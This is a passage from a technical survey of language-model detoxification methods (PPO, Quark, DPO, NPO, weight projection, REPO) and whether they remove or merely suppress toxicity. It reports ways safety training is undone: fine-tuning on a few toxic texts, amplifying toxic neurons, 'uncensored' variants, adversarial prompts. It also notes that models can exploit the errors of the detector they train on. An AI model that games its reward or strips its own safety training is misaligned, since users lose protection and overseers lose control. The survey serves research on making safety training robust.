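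Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts that the new model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each text. With $\beta = 0.1$, a text that has become 148 times more probable ($e^5$) has its reward reduced by 0.5, which is half the toxicity scale. The penalty preserves variety and also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate.

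Most of the remaining design choices concern the reward. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) used a classifier trained to be less biased about social identities. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compares a single reward for the whole text with a separate reward for each sentence. The single reward is 1 minus the text's Perspective score. Each sentence's reward is the score of the text before the sentence is added minus the score after. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, but each one reflects how much its sentence changed the score. Training with sentence rewards reached lower toxicity in fewer steps, with better fluency.

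Researchers still use PPO detoxification to test new training techniques. *RL-IF* (2026) applies it to GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and selects training samples by their estimated influence, much as IF-Guide does for tokens. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with the standard procedure. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses one hate-speech detector for the reward and another for the test, which is sensible because a model can learn to exploit the errors of the detector it trains on. But the test detector, which comes from a widely copied software example, was built for Danish, so it's unclear what its scores mean for English text.

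### Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains on scores with little more than the ordinary next-token loss. The experiment started with GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model writes a continuation of each prompt, Perspective API scores it, and the scored text goes into a pool. Quark then sorts the pool by score, divides it into five equal groups and gives each group its own label, a new token in the vocabulary. The model trains on texts from all five groups, with the label placed before the prompt. After a period of training, it writes new continuations using the label of the least toxic group. These go into the pool, and the cycle repeats. After training, every prompt gets the label of the least toxic group.

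For a text $y$ from group $k$ with label $r_k$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x, r_k) - \beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. No gradient has to pass through the toxicity score, because the score only determines the label. The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, whereas PPO's penalty uses only the sampled text.

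The labels resemble the toxicity tags that Gehman and colleagues tried with much less success, but each of Quark's labels covers a fifth of the pool, so none of them is rare. Repeated sampling from the current model also matters. When the new continuations came from the original GPT-2 instead of the current model with its best label, the toxicity probability on validation prompts was 0.183 instead of 0.035. Training only on the least toxic group lowered the probability further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The more toxic texts are therefore useful too, because they give the model varied language to learn from while the labels keep their toxicity separate.

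The main test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, along with prompts for short stories to see whether the effect carried over. A larger GPT-2 measured the perplexity of the output.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, web | Toxicity probability, web | Perplexity, web | Toxicity probability, stories | Perplexity, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
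| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Both methods reduced toxicity far more than further training on clean web text, which left the toxicity probability at 0.360 on the same web prompts. Quark did slightly better than PPO on every measure in the table and took about 100 GPU-hours.

Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the human ratings are better evidence. Three raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 web prompts and 100 story prompts. On the web prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic than untreated GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied at 12% each, although Lu, Welleck and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. On the story prompts, Quark had a small advantage over PPO (15% against 8%). Raters also found Quark's text more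 fluent than PPO's, by 28% to 18% on the web prompts and 32% to 20% on the story prompts. The case for choosing Quark over PPO in 2022 was therefore mostly its fluency and simplicity.

### Direct preference optimisation

Quark still has to sample and score new text throughout training, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from a fixed set of pairs. In detoxification, each pair contains a preferred, non-toxic continuation $y^+$ and a rejected, toxic continuation $y^-$ of the same prompt $x$. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same objective that PPO maximises.

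That objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible text, so nobody can use the formula directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

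$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The next step is an assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Both texts answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Training maximises the probability of the recorded preferences, which gives the loss for one pair:

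$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The first logarithm is positive if the non-toxic text has become more probable than it was in the original model, and the second is positive if the toxic text has. The margin is the first logarithm minus the second, multiplied by $\beta$. The loss falls as the margin grows.

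In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, the original model gives log-probabilities of −20 to the non-toxic text and −18 to the toxic one, so the toxic text is about seven times as probable ($e^2$). Before training, the model to be trained is identical to the original, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

| State of the model | Log-probability, non-toxic | Log-probability, toxic | Margin | Loss |
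|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After some training | −19 | −21 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Alternative outcome | −25 | −27 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

After some training, the non-toxic text has gained 1 and the toxic text has lost 3. The margin is $0.1 \times (1 + 3) = 0.4$ and the loss is 0.513. The non-toxic text is now about seven times as probable as the toxic one.

The gradient for a single pair explains how training moves the model there. With $m$ for the margin, it is

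$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient combines an ordinary training step on the non-toxic text with a reversed one on the toxic text. The factor in front falls from 0.050 at the start to 0.040 at a margin of 0.4, so pairs the model already orders well affect the update less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could break down without this weighting. The constant $\beta$ again controls how far the model moves. With $\beta = 1$, the same change in log-probabilities would give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018, and training on this pair would nearly stop.

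DPO removes the separate reward model, the additional network and the sampling during training. The original model's log-probabilities don't change, so they can be computed once. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Large trained with DPO had low toxicity, but that its share of distinct word pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.87 for the untreated model.

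### When both probabilities fall

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so the last row of the table has the same loss as the row above it, even though the non-toxic text has become 148 times less probable than it was originally. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that such drops happen in practice, with the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers falling sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

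The lost probability has to go to other texts, and whether that does harm depends on which ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked at which texts gained probability in a very small experiment, training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more probable.

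Their explanation starts from the last layer, where the model computes the logits by comparing an internal vector with a vector for each token. Training moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which cancels whatever the two have in common. If "No" is preferred to "Never", their shared negative meaning cancels, and the remaining direction may fit "Yes" better than "No". For longer answers, the preferred text's probability tends to fall more when the model's internal vectors for the two texts are similar.

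In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) notes that the theory is still incomplete.

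The experiment concerned refusals, and no one has shown an equally large reversal in detoxification. Problems would probably be most likely with pairs that differ only in a swear word replaced by a milder one. It therefore seems prudent to track the probability of the non-toxic texts during training as well as the loss.

### Where the pairs come from

The loss works with pairs from any source. People can create them by choosing between two answers or by rewriting toxic sentences politely, but both methods are expensive. Much detoxification work uses a classifier to choose between answers instead.

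In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, an open model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used a text classifier to choose the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on these pairs, the share of toxic replies to new comments fell from 23% to 11%. They also chose pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of its text. The share then fell to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. The differences between methods are too small to rank them, since the test had only 100 comments and each model was trained once. The text classifier also scored the test, which gave the model trained on its pairs an advantage.

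Pairing the most and least toxic of five replies can produce a preference between two acceptable answers. If 23% of replies are toxic, then for at least a quarter of comments all five replies are probably harmless ($0.77^5 = 0.27$). *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) avoids this by requiring that the preferred answer have a Perspective score of at most 0.5 and that the two scores differ by more than 0.3.

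*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* by Zhang, Jiang and Zou (January 2026) has the model find and correct its own toxic text. The model first writes freely and marks expressions in its own output as toxic. The 50 most frequent ones become a list of warning signs. The model then continues prompts from ToxiGen. Whenever it produces an expression from the list, the program asks it whether the sentence is toxic. If it answers yes, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. Each original sentence and its rewrite form a pair for DPO.

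Zhang, Jiang and Zou compared these pairs with two existing collections, ParaDetox (made with the help of crowd workers) and DetoxLLM (made with ChatGPT). The table gives the share of continuations of 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts that had a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Model | Untreated | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Own pairs | Perplexity, untreated → own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
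| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 |

The model's own pairs worked best in every case. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, and for Qwen it rose from 60.5% to 63.2%. The higher perplexities don't necessarily indicate damage, because a perplexity near 2 usually means very predictable text. However, the most toxic continuation still scored above 0.9 for every model, so the training made severe toxicity rarer but didn't eliminate it.

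Part of the advantage probably comes from the prompts, since the models' own pairs and the test both used ToxiGen and the other two collections did not. Zhang, Jiang and Zou ran a fairer comparison with CMD, a method that finds toxic passages with a separate network and rewrites them with another language model. With the same 6,000 prompts, CMD reduced the toxic share for Llama 3.2 3B from 26.8% to 14.4%, and the self-made pairs reduced it to 11.4%. Another possible factor is that ParaDetox changes each sentence as little as possible. Its pairs had a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the self-made pairs, and Razin and colleagues found similar pairs harmful. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

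Zhang, Jiang and Zou's procedure needs neither human labels nor outside tools, but it relies on the model's own judgement of toxicity, which comes from earlier instruction tuning. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning wrongly marked 53% of harmless statements as toxic, compared with 1% for the instruction-tuned version. A developer starting from an untuned model would need another source of judgements.

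The same kind of pairs can be used with other losses. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the preference to the model's internal representations rather than its output probabilities.

### From English to other languages

Most toxicity data is in English, so it would be useful if training in English also made a model less toxic in other languages, such as Korean or Spanish. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English preference pairs. They then tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages, most of them translated from RealToxicityPrompts, and sampled 25 continuations per prompt.

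| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 |

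The figures are averages over all 17 languages. Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, but less in the larger ones. Li, Yong and Bach attribute the smaller drop to the adapters, which made up less than 2% of the trainable parameters. The output also became less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied. For Aya-23, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

The transfer seems to work because the model stores toxicity in a form that its languages share. In mGPT, Li, Yong and Bach identified 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons (units whose activations promote particular tokens) that were active before toxic continuations. Some of them promoted sexual or insulting words in several languages. Directly lowering these neurons' activations reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also lowered these activations in all languages.

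If this explanation is right, the transfer should be weaker for languages that the model represents differently from English. In a test of this, the accuracy of matching sentences to their English translations using mGPT's internal vectors correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and other Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least. These four also had the least text in mGPT's training data. The experiment left out languages that Perspective API doesn't support, which tend to have even less data, so the average over 17 languages is probably too optimistic for those languages. Translated prompts also reveal little about insults specific to a culture.

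Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) later had much less success with training in English. In *Breaking mBad!*, they fine-tuned four multilingual models on neutral sentences in one language at a time, using the ordinary next-token loss. They had only 300 sentences per language, taken from polite versions of toxic ones. The next table gives Aya Expanse 8B's results on toxic prompts, averaged over seven test languages. Before training, its average toxicity score was 23.1 out of 100.

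| Training language | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on similar scripts and on each language's share of the pretraining data. Their results for English fit this conclusion poorly, since English shares its script with Spanish and German and usually has the largest share of training data. (They mistakenly attribute Arabic's 2.3-point improvement to English.) Another model, mT5, improved by 14 to 15 points whichever language it was trained on. Such a uniform effect suggests a general change in how the model writes that depends little on the training language.

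On neutral prompts, the training mostly made Aya Expanse more toxic. Its average score doubled from 10.5 to 21.0 after training on English and rose by 13.2 points after training on Chinese. This may be because fine-tuning on a few hundred plain sentences weakened the model's earlier instruction tuning.

The two studies differ too much to contradict each other. The preference-pair study used about 80 times as many examples, and its loss explicitly lowered the probability of toxic text, while the other study only trained the model to imitate neutral sentences. For a developer with English data, the results favour preference pairs over neutral text. They also support testing the model separately in every language it will serve, on both harmless and toxic prompts.

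## Does training remove toxicity or only suppress it?

A model that has stopped producing toxic text may have lost the ability to do so, or may still have it but use it less often. Its toxicity score can be the same in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who releases weights, because users retrain open-weight models, which could bring suppressed behaviour back. Researchers have studied the question by comparing a model's weights and activations before and after detoxification, and by trying to restore the toxicity.

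### What DPO changes inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first looked for toxicity inside untreated GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They used 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic to train and test a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Its input was the model's last-layer internal vector, averaged over the comment's tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction in the model's activations, and text whose vector points further along this direction is more likely to be toxic.

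They then searched for weights that push the internal vector in this direction. Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has a feed-forward part with 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how active it is, and a value vector $v_i$, which determines what it adds to the internal vector $x$. The feed-forward part adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero. If $u_w$ is the vector for token $w$, the neuron's contribution multiplies that token's unnormalised probability by $e^{m_i\,(u_w\cdot v_i)}$. Suppose $u_w\cdot v_i = 0.5$ for a swear word. An activation of 4 multiplies the word's probability relative to a token the neuron doesn't affect by 7.4, but an activation of 1 multiplies it by only 1.6. Lower activations can therefore make a model swear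 less without any change to the value vector.

Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted sexual terms or insults such as "idiots". Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's internal vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors contribute to toxic output.

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair, and PPLM used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards a toxic alternative. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. On 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

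DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This included the toxic value vectors, but their neurons were less active after training. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted the internal vector away from the regions where the toxic neurons' keys respond, a shift they call an offset.

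The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive for a given text, but GPT-2's version of $g$ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If 10,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1, and DPO shifts each of their value vectors by −0.01 along some direction, these shifts together move the internal vector by +10 along that direction. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model favours small, scattered changes.

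To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the detoxified model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and perplexity didn't rise. This is good evidence that the toxic value vectors still work, but the change doesn't exactly reverse DPO, because it makes each neuron respond more strongly to the same inputs. It would probably make untreated GPT-2 more toxic as well, and the comparison doesn't include that case.

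### The effect is spread across the network

If DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, suppressing those neurons in an untreated model should have a similar effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee from the earlier study, tested this on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained each model with DPO, recorded the neurons' average activations, and then set the 256 most toxic neurons in the untreated model to those averages. In a further test, they did the same for every neuron that DPO had made less toxic.

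| Model | Untreated | 256 toxic neurons changed | All neurons made less toxic changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

These toxicity scores come from Detoxify, which is why GPT-2's starting value differs from the 0.453 that Perspective API gave. The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8% after switching the toxic neurons off completely. The share depends on the method but is well below half in both versions.

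Most of the effect comes from small changes to neurons throughout the network. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons pushed less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest pushed more. These changes largely cancel out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that pushed less, about 239,000 of them in Llama, into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. Every such neuron fits one of the groups by definition, so the grouping describes the effect more than it explains it.

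This corrects Lee and colleagues' account of which neurons matter, but supports their view that DPO leaves the underlying ability in place. The value vectors after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before it. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back.

However, similar weights alone are fairly weak evidence. A vector can change by about 14% of its length and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, and, as the offset shows, many small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour. Trying to restore the toxicity is a more direct test of whether it has gone.

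### Harmless fine-tuning can make a model more toxic

Most people fine-tune released models for purposes unrelated to toxicity. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) measured how such training affects a model's toxicity. They trained each of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that isn't meant to contain anything toxic. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that are added to them. Training took one pass over the data on a single modest GPU.

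They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted the replies that a hate-speech classifier scored above 0.5. The base model in the table is the version before the developer's instruction tuning. Microsoft hasn't released that version of its Phi models.

| Model | Base model | Released chat model | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
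| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic, and the change in Llama 2 was too small to be credible. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B returned almost to the level of their base models, as one would expect if instruction tuning had only suppressed the toxicity and Dolly had removed the suppression. But Gemma 2B became much more toxic than its base model.

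Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the rise in toxicity after fine-tuning. Models may forget their safety training, in which case each should drift back towards its own base rate. Or they may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case all should end up at a similar rate. The results fit the second explanation slightly better, since all six models ended between 5.8% and 8.8%, and the one with the most toxic base model finished lowest. This isn't decisive, because only four base rates are known, but it does mean that a rise in toxicity after fine-tuning isn't enough to prove that the toxicity was there all along.

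The effect is also hard to predict from a model's description. Hawkins and colleagues tested popular variants that other developers had published. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 produced toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3%, but a version of Gemma 2 2B altered to refuse less often stayed at 0.8%. None of the variants' documentation reported safety tests.

A model whose weights are private can still become more toxic if customers can fine-tune it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that this could happen to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A version fine-tuned on Dolly produced a death threat and a sexual insult, while the original model produced nothing similar in the same test.

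### Training against toxic text alone

If preference training mostly hides toxicity, a method that targets toxic text more directly might remove it. The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training step on toxic text. IF-Guide did this for selected tokens while training normally on the rest. Used alone, gradient ascent soon makes a model write gibberish. The log-probability of a text has no lower limit, and the push to reduce it stays equally strong after the text has become extremely unlikely, so the weights keep changing.

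Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization*, makes the push fade. It takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred text:

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is the unwanted text, and $\rho$ is its current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.02 once the text is 10,000 times less likely than in the original model, so training nearly stops for that text.

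NPO was designed to make a model forget particular documents. In the main experiment, these were biographies of fictional authors, and NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of them. Toxicity is a harder target because it isn't confined to a list of documents. NPO's loss, like DPO's, also depends only on output probabilities, so it doesn't require the model's internal representation of toxicity to change.

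### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

A developer can also edit the weights directly. DeTox (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) removes a set of toxic directions from the value vectors without gradient descent. The published version of the paper, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (2025), calls the method ProFS.

The procedure feeds pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtracts their internal vectors at each layer. The differences reflect toxicity, but also topic and common words. It therefore removes the component along the average vector of the non-toxic sentences, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then gives the strongest remaining directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$. The edit removes these from the matrix $W$ of value vectors:

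$$W_{\text{new}} = \Big(I - \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^\top\Big) W$$

In two dimensions, if the toxic direction is (1, 0), the edit turns a value vector of (3, 4) into (0, 4). The neuron with that vector then adds nothing in the toxic direction, however active it is. Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 medium and ten from the larger models, editing only the middle and later layers. The table compares the edit, which used 500 pairs, with DPO, which used 2,000. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score on a scale of 100.

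| Model | Toxicity: untreated | DPO | DeTox | Perplexity: untreated | DPO | DeTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

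DeTox reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, with a quarter of the data. DPO might have done better with more pairs, since Lee and colleagues used about three times as many and cut GPT-2's score by more than half. The edit also tolerates labelling errors, because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference vector, and the main directions don't depend on the sign. But removing the common-word component first is essential. Without that step, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the output became nonsense.

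The edit deletes something from the weights, which DPO doesn't appear to do, but considerable toxicity remained in every model. One reason may be that the edit doesn't change the attention layers or the earlier layers, which can still push the internal vector in a toxic direction. Projection also removes movement both towards and away from toxicity, so it may disable some neurons that were suppressing toxic words. The comparison covers only toxicity immediately after the edit, not whether fine-tuning would restore the toxicity. The method needs no backpropagation, but the developer must be able to read the model's activations and overwrite its weights.

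More recent work suggests that toxicity is difficult to remove from larger models because its direction changes from layer to layer. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained separate toxicity probes at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most pairs of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to make the internal vectors of toxic sentences perpendicular to the toxic directions at nine layers. Another loss kept the vectors of Wikipedia text close to their original directions. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% for a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. In one of the four models, Qwen2.5 7B, the toxic component grew at some late layers during training, even though the loss penalised it.

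### REPO: making toxic and harmless text indistinguishable

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (February 2026), by Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, proposes REPO, which trains a model until a classifier can no longer tell from the model's internal vectors whether the text is toxic. REPO trains on Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and doesn't need a toxic direction in advance.

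REPO combines two losses. The retain loss protects ordinary language. At every token of a prompt and its non-toxic continuation, it measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{\le t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\le t})\big)$$

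where $s$ is the text and $T$ is its length in tokens.

The other loss, $L_{\text{disc}}$, comes from a discriminator, a small two-layer network attached to the model's last layer. For each token, it receives the internal vector and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a toxic text. The loss is high when the estimate is wrong. The discriminator learns to lower $L_{\text{disc}}$, but the language model learns to raise it while keeping the retain loss low:

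$$\text{discriminator: } \min L_{\text{disc}}, \qquad \text{language model: } \min\; \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)L_{\text{disc}}$$

A gradient reversal layer between the two networks makes it possible to train both at once. It leaves the internal vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass.

Suppose a token from a toxic text has an internal vector that is a single number, $h = 1.1$, and the discriminator's estimate is $\sigma(2h) = 0.90$. The gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to $h$ is $2 \times (0.90 - 1) = -0.2$. An ordinary training step of size 1 would raise $h$ to 1.3 and make the token easier to recognise as toxic. After the reversal, the gradient is +0.2, and the step lowers $h$ to 0.9 and the estimate to 0.86.

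The last layer's internal vector determines the logits. If that vector is the same after a toxic passage as after a harmless one, the model will predict the same next token in both cases and can't continue the abuse. The retain loss keeps the harmless passage's vector in place, so training should move the toxic passage's vector towards it.

On RealToxicityPrompts, REPO lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium from 0.513 to 0.206 and that of Gemma 2B from 0.486 to 0.215. DPO lowered them to 0.224 and 0.244, so REPO's advantage at this stage was small. NPO reached 0.230 on GPT-2 medium but only 0.439 on Gemma. REPO raised the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 only from 28.0 to 28.2, and it didn't lower Gemma's accuracy on MMLU.

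### Retraining on ten toxic examples

Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to restore the toxicity by fine-tuning the detoxified models for three passes on ten toxic texts from the training pairs. The table gives averages over three runs on RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows how much of the original reduction in toxicity this fine-tuning undid.

| Model | Method | Untreated | Detoxified | After retraining | Reduction undone |
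|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium | NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma 2B | NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 47% |

REPO was the most durable method on both models. On a smaller GPT-2, it kept its advantage over DPO and NPO with up to 50 toxic examples. It also best resisted adversarial prompts, which attackers optimise to bring back unwanted output.

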